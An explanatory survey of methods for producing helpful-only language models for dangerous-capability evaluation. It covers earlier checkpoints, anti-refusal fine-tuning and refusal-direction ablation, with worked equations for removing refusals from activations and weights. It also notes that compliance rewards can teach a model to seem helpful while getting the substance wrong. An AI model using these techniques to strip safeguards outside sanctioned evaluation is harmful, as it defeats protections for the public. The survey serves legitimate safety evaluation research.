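# Comparing ways of producing helpful-only language models

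## What a helpful-only model is and what a comparison has to measure

A helpful-only language model follows its users' requests without refusing the harmful ones. Companies train the models they offer to the public (deployed models) to refuse certain requests, such as those for help making a chemical weapon. This training makes it hard to test a deployed model for dangerous abilities, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have helped. Evaluators therefore test a helpful-only counterpart to find out what the deployed model could do if its refusals failed.

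Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, list three ways refusals can fail. An attacker can find a jailbreak, an input that gets a safety-trained model to comply without any change to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A customer can train the refusals away through the developer's fine-tuning service. Or someone can steal the weights of a version that never refused. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with the hardware can retrain the model to remove its refusals. Testing the deployed model gives only a lower bound on the harm it could do, because nobody can try every jailbreak.

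Helpful-only models also have an older, more mundane use in training other models. *Building Helpful-Only Large Language Models* (Ko, Yang and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to Constitutional AI, a 2022 training method in which a helpful-only model answered harmful prompts, criticised its own answers against a list of principles and rewrote them. Ko and colleagues want a model for this use to be generally capable, refuse rarely, and judge answers fairly under whatever safety policy the developer picks. Someone evaluating dangerous capabilities doesn't need the fair judgement, but does need the helpful-only model to resemble a particular deployed model.

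### Where refusals come from

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Instruction tuning turns it into an assistant. This usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the model learns to imitate example answers, and often continues with direct preference optimization (DPO), where it learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model then writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Safety training is any part of this process that teaches the model to refuse or limit harmful help. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, throughout training.

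The Allen Institute for AI released every checkpoint and all the data for its Olmo 3 model family, so the whole training sequence is public. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens, a stage for long documents, and then SFT, DPO and RL. The team deliberately included instruction data in midtraining, so even the base model has been trained on examples of a user asking and an assistant answering.

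Olmo 3 has no separate safety stage at the end of training, so taking an earlier checkpoint does not give the deployed model minus its refusals. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the family's data mix, in which a safety dataset called CoCoNot supplies 10,957 of the 2.1 million SFT examples, alongside mathematics, chat and logic puzzles, and 2,203 of the roughly 150,000 DPO pairs. Commercial developers describe something similar in less detail. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026), the company first fine-tunes on transcripts that reason about its refusal policy, then runs reinforcement learning on benign and harmful queries together to sharpen the boundary between them. Bowen and colleagues conclude that a model from "before" safety training may never have existed, in which case the developer has to build a helpful-only model deliberately.

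Measurements on the Olmo checkpoints show that refusals appear early and later become less frequent. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter models on harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench and AILuminate test sets, taking one response per request. Another language model judged whether the final answer gave substantive harmful help. Olmo 3 has an Instruct branch, which answers directly, and a Think branch, which writes out its reasoning first.

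| Olmo 3 7B checkpoint | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

SFT accounts for nearly all of the safety gain here. DPO then raised the unsafe rate in both branches, and the RL that followed lowered it again on SORRY-Bench, but never to the level of the Instruct model after SFT. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) offers a likely reason. It found samples in Dolci, the data used in these stages, that teach a model to comply with unsafe requests. Safety also got worse through DPO on the paper's own benchmarks.

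In the base model's row, the unsafe rate is 39%, but the other 61% cannot be read as a refusal rate because answers that ramble or miss the point also count as harmless. Some may well be real refusals, though, since *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that models pick up some capacity to refuse in pretraining. Training with no obvious connection to safety can also change the unsafe rate a lot. When the Olmo team ran RL directly on the base model, the version trained on general data gave unsafe answers to 55.7% of SORRY-Bench, and the version trained on instruction-following data to 10.3%. Latif and colleagues warn that these versions differ in both data and objectives, so the figures describe particular checkpoints and do not isolate a cause.

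Refusal also depends on the instructions a model is given, not only on its weights. xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025) reports that the model refused far more harmful requests once the company put its refusal policy in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. A model can also hold back without refusing. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* explains that the company trained GPT-5 to give the most helpful answer that stays within its safety rules, whereas earlier models learned either to comply fully or to decline. Such an answer may leave out the very details that a capability test checks for, and counting refusals would not detect the omission.

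### Filters outside the model

Many services add a second barrier called a classifier, a separate model that reads the user's prompt or the assistant's answer and blocks text it labels as harmful. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes models built for this purpose, which sort content according to a policy that the operator supplies. OpenAI advises against using them as the assistant that people talk to. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public account of how its models should behave, calls the model's own behaviour only one component of the company's safety strategy.

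An evaluator has to treat a model's learned refusals and a classifier's blocks as different problems, even though they can look the same to a user, who gets an unhelpful message either way. Switching off a classifier stops the blocking but leaves the model's weights unchanged, so a model that learned to refuse will still refuse. Bowen and colleagues found that this happened in Meta's published cybersecurity tests of Llama 3, where the company reported results "without guardrails" and the models still persistently refused. Conversely, an active classifier will block some of a helpful-only model's answers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) therefore lists a helpful-only model and the ability to disable classifiers as separate items that a developer might grant to outside testers.

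### What refusals do to a score

Suppose an evaluator gives a deployed model 100 questions on a dangerous subject. The model refuses 40 and answers the other 60, getting 45 right. Counting each refusal as a wrong answer gives a score of 45%. Leaving the refusals out gives 45 of 60, or 75%. The evaluator wants to know how many of the 100 the model would get right if it tried them all, and that is

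true score = 0.60 × 75% + 0.40 × *p*,

where *p* is the model's accuracy on the questions it refused. The test says nothing about *p*. If the model could have answered none of them the true score is 45%, and if it could have answered all of them it is 85%. The figure of 75% is right only if the refused questions are exactly as easy for the model as the attempted ones, and there is little reason to expect that, because the model did not pick its 40 refusals at random. They are presumably the questions that look most dangerous, which may be the hardest on the list or merely the most bluntly worded. Partial answers add to the trouble, as some of the 15 "wrong" answers could be correct ones with the important step left out.

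The size of this problem depends on the form of the questions. Bowen and colleagues used a set of about 400 multiple-choice questions on hazardous chemistry, which the deployed models they tested rarely refused. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open requests and kept the 39 that a safety classifier marked as unsafe. OpenAI's o1 complied with between 10% and 15% of these and GPT-4o with about 50%, although the two models showed similar knowledge of the subject, at 70–75% accuracy. An evaluator who had only the open requests and scored refusals as failures would have ranked GPT-4o far above o1. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem but test a narrower ability, since picking the right option is much easier than writing out a working procedure.

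Making a model answer more questions does not by itself make its score a more accurate measure of its abilities. Ko and colleagues ran SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, on an ordinary aligned model and on a copy they had fine-tuned to comply. The aligned model left 20.0% of the questions unattempted and got 4.57% of its attempts right. The copy left only 6.7% unattempted but got 3.59% of its attempts right. As a share of all questions, correct answers fell from about 3.7% to 3.3%. The copy may have lost some knowledge, or it may only have produced less of what it had. These are small models on a hard test, and many of the missing answers were probably admissions of ignorance, not safety refusals.

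### Four routes and the access they need

Evaluators have four ways of getting a helpful-only model, or something close to one.

- The developer can go back to a checkpoint from before safety training, or from before most of it. Outsiders can do this only if the developer shares the checkpoint or has published it, as the Allen Institute did with Olmo 3.
- Anti-refusal fine-tuning continues the deployed model's training with examples or rewards that favour compliance. It takes either the weights or a fine-tuning interface, through which the developer runs the training on data that the customer sends in.
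- Refusal ablation makes use of a direction in the model's activations (the intermediate numbers that it computes from an input) along which refused and accepted requests differ, and removes that direction from the activations or from the weights. It takes the weights, or an unusually generous interface that lets an outsider alter activations while the model runs.
- Jailbreak prompting leaves the model alone and looks for inputs that get it to comply. Prompts are all the access it takes, so anyone who can use the deployed model can try it.

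Charnock and colleagues sort access into three depths. Black-box access means sending prompts and reading outputs, grey-box access adds things like fine-tuning on custom data and viewing some activations, and white-box access includes changing the activations. Jailbreaks are black-box work and ablation is white-box work. Sampling from an earlier checkpoint is also black-box, since the tester only sends prompts, but outsiders can't do it for a closed model without the developer's active help. The depth of access a method needs is therefore a poor guide to how easily a tester can get permission to use it.

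### Three criteria

Bowen and colleagues say that a model without safety mitigations should be at least as capable as the deployed version in uncontroversial subjects and should comply fully with every request it is able to fulfil. These requirements correspond to two of the criteria for comparing the routes.

Capability preserved is how much of the deployed model's performance the helpful-only model keeps. An evaluator can measure it directly by giving both models the same tasks from subjects where neither refuses, such as school mathematics.

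The compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that the model tries to fulfil. "Refusals removed" is the change in that rate after treatment, and "residual refusal" is the share of harmful requests the model still refuses. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* introduces software for stripping safeguards from open-weight models. It measures compliance and accuracy separately, then multiplies them into one figure. It also checks whether the text is still well formed.

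Closeness to the deployed model is how near the modified model's score on dangerous tasks comes to the score the deployed model would get if it stopped refusing. Nobody can observe that second score, so people build helpful-only models to estimate it. The estimate is too low if the modified model is damaged or is an unfinished checkpoint, and too high if the model learned something new while losing its refusals.

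A method can do well on one criterion and badly on another. Ko and colleagues instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, in the ordinary way, then fine-tuned a copy of that model on a published dataset meant to undo alignment. They trained a third model from the same base, but filtered the refusals out of the instruction data and added refusals as examples of the worse answer. The refusal rates below come from four sets of prompts, some of which only look harmful.

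| Model | Refusal rate | MMLU (general knowledge) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | Arena-Hard (difficult user questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 53.0% | 63.6 | 63.2 | 21.6 |
| Aligned, then fine-tuned to comply | 21.6% | 63.0 | 23.4 | 4.1 |
| Trained from the base without refusals | 15.1% | 63.5 | 66.3 | 24.6 |

Fine-tuning the aligned model removed more than half of its refusals but also lowered its mathematics score by well over half. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell by only 0.6 points, so an evaluator who checked nothing else would have concluded that its capabilities were intact. Ko and colleagues suspect that such training preserves abilities the model has already mastered and harms those it has only partly acquired. This is a guess, but it fits the collapse on Arena-Hard.

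The model trained without refusals looks better on every measure that matters, and it is better for the purpose Ko and colleagues had in mind. However, it and the aligned model are separate models that share a base and were then trained differently. It scores about three points higher in mathematics and on the difficult user questions, and an evaluator can see those gaps because both models answer those questions. On the requests that the aligned model refuses, the gap could be smaller or larger, and an evaluator can't measure it because the aligned model gives no answers to compare.

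## Routes through training: earlier checkpoints and fine-tuning

A developer can look for a helpful-only model among its own training checkpoints. The base model has only been through pretraining. An early instruction-tuned checkpoint already works as an assistant but has not gone through some of the later training stages. A helpful-only branch is a separate model that the developer trains from the same base while leaving out refusals. All three models differ from the deployed model in more than their refusals. Fine-tuning avoids that problem by starting from the deployed model, but the extra training can damage skills or add new ones.

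### Base models

A base model holds much of what the deployed model knows, but an evaluator may struggle to elicit it. The model continues text, so a question has to look like part of a document in which an answer would naturally come next. Layout alone can therefore ruin a score. Ettinger and colleagues found this when choosing a format for the instruction data in Olmo 3's midtraining. When the data included the special markers that separate user and assistant turns, the score on GSM8K (school mathematics) fell from 49.4% to zero, because the model wrote those markers into its answers and the scoring program could no longer read the answers. The model could still do the mathematics, since it scored 46.0% with the same layout in ordinary text.

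Even a well-prompted base model has had little training in using tools or working through long tasks. Outsiders also can't always get access to a base model. For example, the developer of Qwen 3 32B released that model's weights but never released its base model.

Base models refuse some harmful requests. In 2024 researchers gave 100 harmful instructions from the JailbreakBench test set to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and to their chat versions. The base models refused 48% on average, and the chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused only about 3% of harmless instructions, so the base models were reacting to the harmful content. The researchers counted an answer as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as an apology, which probably missed some refusals.

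These rates depend heavily on the prompt format. Qwen's base model could handle the format used for its chat version. Gemma's mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense, so the researchers gave it a simplified format. For LLaMA's base model, they dropped the chat version's usual system prompt because its description of a polite assistant might have caused refusals by itself. A follow-up check on Pythia 12B, an older open base model, suggests this concern was justified. The model refused 13% of the harmful instructions under a bare format and all of them when the description was added, though many of these refusals were claims that it didn't understand or couldn't help.

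One explanation for the refusals is that web text now contains a lot of chatbot output, including refusals. This can't explain all of them, because LLaMA 1 refused about half of the requests even though its pretraining data predate ChatGPT. Its refusals were also short and blunt, unlike those of its chat version. The developers of the other two models may also have put synthetic or instruction-style text into pretraining. The 48% figure comes from only three models, all now old, so it can't be used to estimate the rate in a current base model. Because base models can refuse, an evaluator has to measure their refusals like any other model's.

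### Early instruction-tuned checkpoints

A checkpoint from partway through post-training (everything after pretraining) is much easier to question, but it lacks whatever the later stages teach. Ettinger and colleagues published scores for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model after each stage, so the difference can be measured. Each figure below is the average of three runs.

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | Final model |
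|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 57.9 | 60.6 | 66.5 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 74.9 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 45.8 | 48.6 | 46.2 |

An evaluator could have used the SFT checkpoint to measure the final model's scientific knowledge with almost no error, since the two models' GPQA scores barely differed. But the checkpoint would have understated the final model's programming score by 7 points and its instruction-following score by nearly 12. Hazardous tasks with many steps, such as breaking into a computer network, presumably depend more on the skills that improved.

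The gap is likely to grow as developers do more RL. The Olmo team first stopped RL on its 32-billion-parameter Think model after 750 steps, then continued to 2,300 for the Olmo 3.1 release. Scores were still rising when the team ran out of computing time.

Going back to an earlier checkpoint also doesn't guarantee fewer refusals. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) identified a group of harmful role-play requests to which Olmo 3 became more susceptible during DPO. In 50 attempts at each request, the SFT checkpoint gave harmful answers 39.3% of the time and the DPO checkpoint 70.0%. These requests stood out because of this increase, so the figures are weak evidence about harmful requests in general.

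### Why there may be no "before"

The Olmo 3 Think recipe includes safety data in both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference tuning (DPO). Three safety datasets supply 89,642 of the roughly 2.27 million SFT prompts, or about 4%, and 11,881 of the 200,000 DPO prompts, or about 6%. The RL prompts cover mathematics, coding, instruction-following and general chat, with no safety category. A developer who uses the checkpoint from before RL therefore gets a less skilled model that has still had all of the explicit safety training. A checkpoint from before SFT was not trained on the safety data, but it was not trained to act as an assistant either.

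For the DPO data, the team took the "better" answer to each prompt from Qwen 3 32B and the "worse" one from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B, on the theory that the model learns from a consistent gap in quality. On a harmful prompt, the larger model's answer counts as better whether it refuses or not. This could be one reason Latif and colleagues saw the rate of unsafe answers rise during DPO, although nobody has tested that explanation.

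Some other developers also publish their intermediate models. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), Olmo 2 7B has a checkpoint after each of SFT, DPO and RL, while Apertus 1.5 8B has one after each of SFT, RL, DPO and "a final alignment stage". Even the Apertus checkpoint just before that last stage may have been trained on refusals, because ordinary instruction data often contains them. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) needed to strip the safety training from Olmo 3's instruction data before adding its own. Removing the examples derived from a known safety dataset was not enough, so the work also removed every reply that opened with a refusal.

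A helpful-only branch solves the problem of missing stages because the developer repeats all of post-training with the refusals taken out. The branch is therefore trained on the same kinds of tasks as the deployed model. For Olmo 3 Think 32B, post-training took about 9 of the 56 days between the start of training and the final evaluation. Producing a second branch would thus take far less time than training a second model, though still far more than a short fine-tuning run.

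However, safety examples can teach things besides refusing, which a branch trained without them may not learn. In one of Ettinger and colleagues' trials, adding safety data to a mix of 100,000 reasoning examples raised the average score from 39.2 to 40.9. Most of the gain came from AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality, where the score rose from 19.0 to 33.0. The original mix contained no ordinary conversation, so the safety examples were probably just teaching the model to chat. Leaving them out of a full recipe with plenty of other chat data should matter much less.

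### Safety data in pretraining

The base model may no longer be a neutral starting point, because developers and researchers have begun to put safety measures into pretraining. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each. They rewrote harmful web pages to keep the facts and explain the danger, and turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant declines a request. For some models, they also tagged harmful passages with a marker that a special decoding procedure could later use to drop continuations heading towards harmful text.

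Depending on the model, these measures began at the start of training, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Until then, each model saw only text that had passed a safety filter. Under ordinary sampling, the base models whose measures began at 20% or 60% were the least likely to complete harmful prompts, and the model that saw only filtered text was the most likely. The pattern held after instruction tuning. Filtering out harmful text therefore improved safety less than showing the model such text with a reason to decline. With the special decoding procedure, starting the measures at the beginning of training worked best.

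An evaluator who wants a checkpoint from before these measures can't get one from the model that began them at the start of training. For the model that began them 20% of the way through, the last such checkpoint was trained on 120 billion filtered tokens, out of 600 billion in the full run. It would know less in general than the fully trained model, and particularly little about dangerous subjects.

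Training a second model without the measures would not give a faithful copy either. The model with safety data from the beginning correctly answered 12.7% of the questions in TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, while the one with filtered text answered 6.0%. Average scores over seven tests were much closer, at 37.2% and 36.1%. Sam and colleagues attribute the improvement to the high quality of the rewritten text. They also point out that starting earlier means using more of that text, which makes the effect of timing hard to separate from the effect of quantity. These are very small models with low scores, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger ones.

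*Alignment Pretraining* also supports the idea that behaviour learned in pretraining lasts. The study trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut a measure of misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%, and post-training weakened this effect without erasing it. The study measured misalignment rather than refusals, but its results give developers little reason to assume that later training will remove the effects of safety data used in pretraining.

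Filtering knowledge out of the pretraining data does not bias an estimate made from an earlier checkpoint, because the deployed model lacks that knowledge too. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI removed some hazardous material from the pretraining data of gpt-oss, its open-weight model, and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Refusals learned in pretraining do bias the estimate, because they hide knowledge that the model has.

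### Training refusals away

Anti-refusal fine-tuning starts from the deployed model and so keeps everything that the earlier checkpoints miss. The simplest version is supervised. Someone collects harmful requests with compliant answers and trains the model to imitate the answers. For a request *x* and an example answer made of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₜ, training lowers the loss

L(φ) = − Σᵢ log P(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ᵢ₋₁; φ),

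where φ stands for the model's weights and P is the probability that the model gives to each token of the example answer, having seen the request and the tokens before it. The loss falls as the example answer becomes more likely.

The formula has no term for refusals. They become rarer because probabilities have to add up to one, so a more likely compliant opening leaves less probability for an apology. This helps explain why such training can work quickly. Sam and colleagues cite earlier findings that safety training often affects only the first few tokens of a response, and a model that has begun to comply will usually continue. But the formula rewards copying everything about the example answers, including their length, style and any mistakes.

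Changing all the weights of a large model takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adapters get around this by leaving each original weight matrix W as it is and learning a small correction:

W′ = W + BA.

Here B is a tall, thin matrix and A is a short, wide one. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they contain 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. The trainer can save the adapter as a small file and remove it to get the original model back. The restriction limits the kind of change training can make, but it doesn't confine the change to refusals, because the correction acts on every input.

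As early as 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning could undo a chat model's safety training even when the data were harmless, and Lermen and colleagues removed refusals from Llama 2-Chat with low-rank adapters. Training for better reasoning may also weaken safety training. Latif and colleagues measured 12.3% unsafe answers from Qwen2.5-3B and 16.6% from VibeThinker-3B, a version its developers trained further for reasoning. That increase is too small to make the model helpful-only, so an evaluator who wants a helpful-only model still has to train for compliance deliberately.

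RL offers another way to do that. A grader scores the model's own answers to harmful requests for compliance, and training looks for the weights that maximise

E[*r*(*x*, *y*)],

the average reward *r* over requests *x* and the answers *y* that the model itself produces. Nobody has to write harmful answers for the model to imitate. The training text also stays close to how the model already writes, which should make it less likely to pick up a foreign style.

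Wallace and colleagues added a stage of this kind to gpt-oss. They report that the model refused near 0% of unsafe prompts and, after mild tuning of the training settings, maintained its performance on tests such as GPQA. This is the most encouraging result for the fine-tuning route because it comes from a large reasoning model and a team with OpenAI's own training software. However, GPQA is a multiple-choice test, and Ko and colleagues' experiment with Llama 3.1 8B showed that MMLU, another multiple-choice test, can hide damage.

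One weakness of the method is that the model may learn nothing from requests it always refuses. Many RL methods learn by comparing the scores of several answers to the same request, and if every answer is a refusal, the scores are equal. The Olmo team's version discards groups of answers with equal scores for this reason. Rewarding compliance might also teach a model to sound helpful while getting the substance wrong, because a grader can recognise a willing answer more easily than a correct one, particularly in a specialised subject.

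### Filtering refusals out of instruction data

Ko and colleagues used Refusal-Avoidant Instruction Learning (RAIL) to make their model "trained from the base without refusals". RAIL cleans ordinary instruction data before training and uses almost no harmful examples. It is a published method for building a helpful-only branch rather than modifying a finished model.

Ko and colleagues first filtered two public datasets for refusals, using a classifier they trained on human judgements of whether an answer complied with a request. In WildChat, a set of 838,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT, they cut each conversation at the first refusal. In UltraFeedback, which contains pairs of a better and a worse answer, they dropped every pair whose better answer was a refusal. They kept pairs whose worse answer was a refusal, since these teach the model to avoid refusing.

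The classifier labelled as refusals 42% of the WildChat turns and 42% of the better answers in the UltraFeedback pairs. Those shares look far too high for everyday conversation if the classifier caught only safety refusals. Ko and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't separate refusing for safety from admitting ignorance, so the filter also removes examples of a model being honest about what it can't do. It probably removes some good answers as well.

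The second step adds refusals back as bad examples. Among the remaining pairs, Ko and colleagues picked the 10% whose worse answer most clearly complied with the request. For each, they had GPT-4o mini write a refusal and paired it with the original better answer, marking the refusal as worse. They added refusals because these are easy to produce, whereas most capable models won't write the harmful answers that would serve as good examples.

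In the third step the base model goes through SFT on the filtered conversations and then DPO on the filtered and added pairs. For a request *x* with a better answer *y*⁺ and a worse answer *y*⁻, the DPO loss is

L(θ) = − log σ( β [ log (P(*y*⁺|*x*; θ) / P(*y*⁺|*x*; η)) − log (P(*y*⁻|*x*; θ) / P(*y*⁻|*x*; η)) ] ).

θ denotes the weights being trained, and η is a fixed copy of them from before DPO. Each fraction is how many times more likely an answer is under θ than under η. The function σ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from the copy. The loss falls when the better answer becomes more likely relative to the worse one. If *y*⁻ is a refusal, DPO lowers the probability of refusals directly, while SFT can only lower it indirectly, by making other answers more likely.

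Ko and colleagues tested each step separately. HELP, in the last column, is their benchmark for judging answers fairly.

| SFT data | DPO data | Refusal rate | HELP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None | 71.0% | 29.6% |
| Unfiltered | Unfiltered | 53.0% | 30.1% |
| Filtered | None | 28.8% | 58.7% |
| Filtered | Unfiltered | 29.7% | 50.0% |
| Filtered | Filtered | 17.8% | 68.9% |
| Filtered | Filtered, plus added refusals | 15.1% | 69.9% |

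Filtering the SFT data accounts for most of the effect, and alone reduces the refusal rate from 71% to 29%. The added refusals contribute less than 3 points. Unfiltered UltraFeedback data also reduced refusals when the SFT data were unfiltered, because pairs in which only the worse answer refuses are more than twice as common in the dataset as pairs in which only the better answer refuses.

The paper's headline result is a 30.28% relative reduction in refusal rate compared with the strongest baseline, a copy of the aligned model fine-tuned to comply using the published Shadow-Alignment dataset. In absolute terms, the difference is 6.5 percentage points. RAIL's model still refused 15% of the prompts, even though its training data should have contained almost no refusals to imitate. The classifier may have missed some refusals in that data, and the base model could also have learned to refuse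 during pretraining.

HELP (Helpfulness Evaluation without Limitations from Policies) consists of 196 pairs of answers from an existing safety dataset. In each pair one answer is safe and the other is harmful but more helpful, and the model has to choose the more helpful one. Guessing would score 50%. The ordinary aligned model scored 30.1% and GPT-4o 19.4%, so both mostly chose the safe answer. The best existing safety classifier scored 54.1% and RAIL's model 69.9%. The added refusals improved the result by two pairs, which is too small a difference to mean much with so few pairs.

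HELP matters most for training other models, which was Ko and colleagues' original purpose. A capability evaluator might also use a model that scores well on HELP to grade harmful answers, because an ordinary aligned model could mark them down for being harmful. But a high HELP score doesn't show that a model can write a good harmful answer itself.

RAIL's gains and losses in general skills roughly balanced out. Scores rose in mathematics and on difficult user questions but fell slightly elsewhere, for example from 49.4 to 47.7 on IFEval, which tests instruction following, and from 7.70 to 7.29 out of 10 on MT-Bench, which tests multi-turn conversation. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the RAIL model attempted 97.6% of questions and got 4.76% of its attempts right. Correct answers as a share of all questions rose from about 3.7% for the aligned model to 4.6%, so the aligned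 model may have known the answers to some questions it did not attempt.

RAIL suits a developer who has the base model and the original instruction data. An outsider with only the finished weights can't repeat the developer's post-training, and an attempt would produce a different assistant. The evaluations of open-weight models therefore rely mainly on methods that modify the released version.

### How fine-tuning changes skills

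A model uses the same weights for many tasks, so training on one can overwrite what it needs for another, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Besides the losses in mathematics and on difficult questions described earlier, the Shadow-Alignment copy's IFEval score fell from 49.4 to 34.0 and its MT-Bench score from 7.70 to 6.33. The Shadow-Alignment paper had claimed that the method left general ability intact. Ko and colleagues blame the narrow data that such methods use, which they think steer a model too heavily towards one kind of answer. The quality of the harmful answers can also fall, and an evaluator won't notice this by counting refusals.

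Trainers can limit the damage by penalising movement away from the original model. A common penalty applies to the model's output probabilities, in the same spirit as β in DPO. Another pulls the weights back towards their starting values after every step:

θₙₑₓₜ = θ + α*g* − αλ(θ − θ₀),

where *g* is the direction that improves the reward, α the step size, θ₀ the original weights and λ the strength of the pull. Latif and colleagues used this second penalty while training VibeThinker-3B in the opposite direction, to refuse more. Its score on 200 mathematics problems started at 93.0%. It ended at 92.5% with the pull and 91.5% without it, while a run with a more standard RL method ended at 88.0%. The first two differ by only two problems, and the third run used different data, so this is weak evidence that the pull helped. All these runs also rewarded helpful answers to harmless requests, and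 the third still cost the model 5 points in mathematics. Training on compliance could plausibly do similar damage.

Fine-tuning can also improve the capability that the evaluator is measuring. For example, a model trained on thousands of compliant answers to chemistry questions may learn some chemistry from them. The risk is greatest when the training data cover the same subjects as the test. In their worst-case runs on gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues deliberately trained the model on biology tasks, and they attribute the higher scores partly to the loss of refusals and partly to new skill. They also tested a version with only the anti-refusal training, which makes it possible to separate the two effects.

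The right version depends on the question. Testing the biology-trained model gives an estimate of what a well-funded attacker could do with published weights. The version with only anti-refusal training is a better guide to what the deployed model can already do, provided that the training neither taught it the subject nor changed its behaviour in other ways. Sam and colleagues cite evidence that the second condition can also fail, because fine-tuning a model on one harmful task can make it misbehave on others.

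## Routes without training: refusal ablation and jailbreak prompting

Refusal ablation and jailbreak prompting avoid fine-tuning's risk of adding new skills because neither trains the model on answers. Ablation removes part of the model's computation, and a jailbreak changes only the prompt.

### Activations and directions

A language model represents each token of its input as a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. The vector starts as a fixed entry that the model looks up for that token. It then passes through the model's layers, and each layer adds to it in two steps. An attention block adds information gathered from the tokens so far, and a small network called an MLP adds the result of processing the vector on its own. For the token at position *i*, a layer computes

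x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ), and then xᵢ (next layer) = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ).

Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and its values at any point are the residual-stream activations. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

A direction in this space is also a vector. The dot product r·x measures how far an activation x points along a direction r by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. Many researchers think models represent concepts such as truth or sentiment as directions. If refusal also has a direction, an evaluator could delete it.

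### Finding and removing the refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on a set of harmful requests and a set of everyday harmless ones. They recorded the activations at the tokens between the end of the request and the start of the answer, where the model has read everything but written nothing. They then averaged the activations for each set and subtracted:

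r = (average over harmful requests) − (average over harmless requests).

To ablate this direction, they replaced every activation x with

x′ = x − r(r·x)/(r·r).

The fraction (r·x)/(r·r) is the number of copies of r that x contains. Subtracting that many copies leaves an activation with r·x′ = 0.

Suppose that activations had only two entries. Two harmful requests produce (4, 5) and (6, 3), which average to (5, 4), and two harmless ones produce (1, 1) and (3, −1), which average to (2, 0). The refusal direction is the difference between the averages, r = (5, 4) − (2, 0) = (3, 4), with r·r = 25. If a new harmful request produces x = (7, 1), then r·x = 3×7 + 4×1 = 25, so the component of x along r is (25/25)r = r. Ablation subtracts this component, giving x′ = (7, 1) − (3, 4) = (4, −3), which has no component along r because 3×4 + 4×(−3) = 0. Adding r works the other way, turning the harmless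 average (2, 0) into the harmful average (5, 4).

The subtraction gives a different r for every layer and token position, so Arditi and colleagues tested each candidate on a separate set of requests. They picked the one whose removal suppressed refusals most, considering only candidates that induced refusals when added and barely changed the model's predictions on harmless requests when removed. They excluded the last layers, where a direction may only represent the opening word of an apology. Some of the method's reputation for doing little damage must come from this selection step, which discards the most damaging candidates.

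### Writing the edit into the weights

An evaluator can apply the edit while the model runs, at every layer and token, or write it into the weights once. Each block adds to the residual stream by multiplying some input t by a weight matrix W:

x (after) = x (before) + Wt.

If x (before) has no component along r, only Wt can introduce one. Removing r from every column of W prevents that:

W′ = W − r(rᵀW)/(r·r),

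where rᵀW is the list of dot products between r and the columns of W. The product W′t is a weighted sum of the new columns. These are all at right angles to r, so their sum is too. In the two-dimensional example, a column (7, 1) becomes (4, −3), and no multiple of (4, −3) has any component along r. The token vectors that start the stream need the same treatment. After that the argument carries through layer by layer, and Arditi and colleagues prove that the two versions of the edit are equivalent. The weight version produces an ordinary model file that anyone can run without special software.

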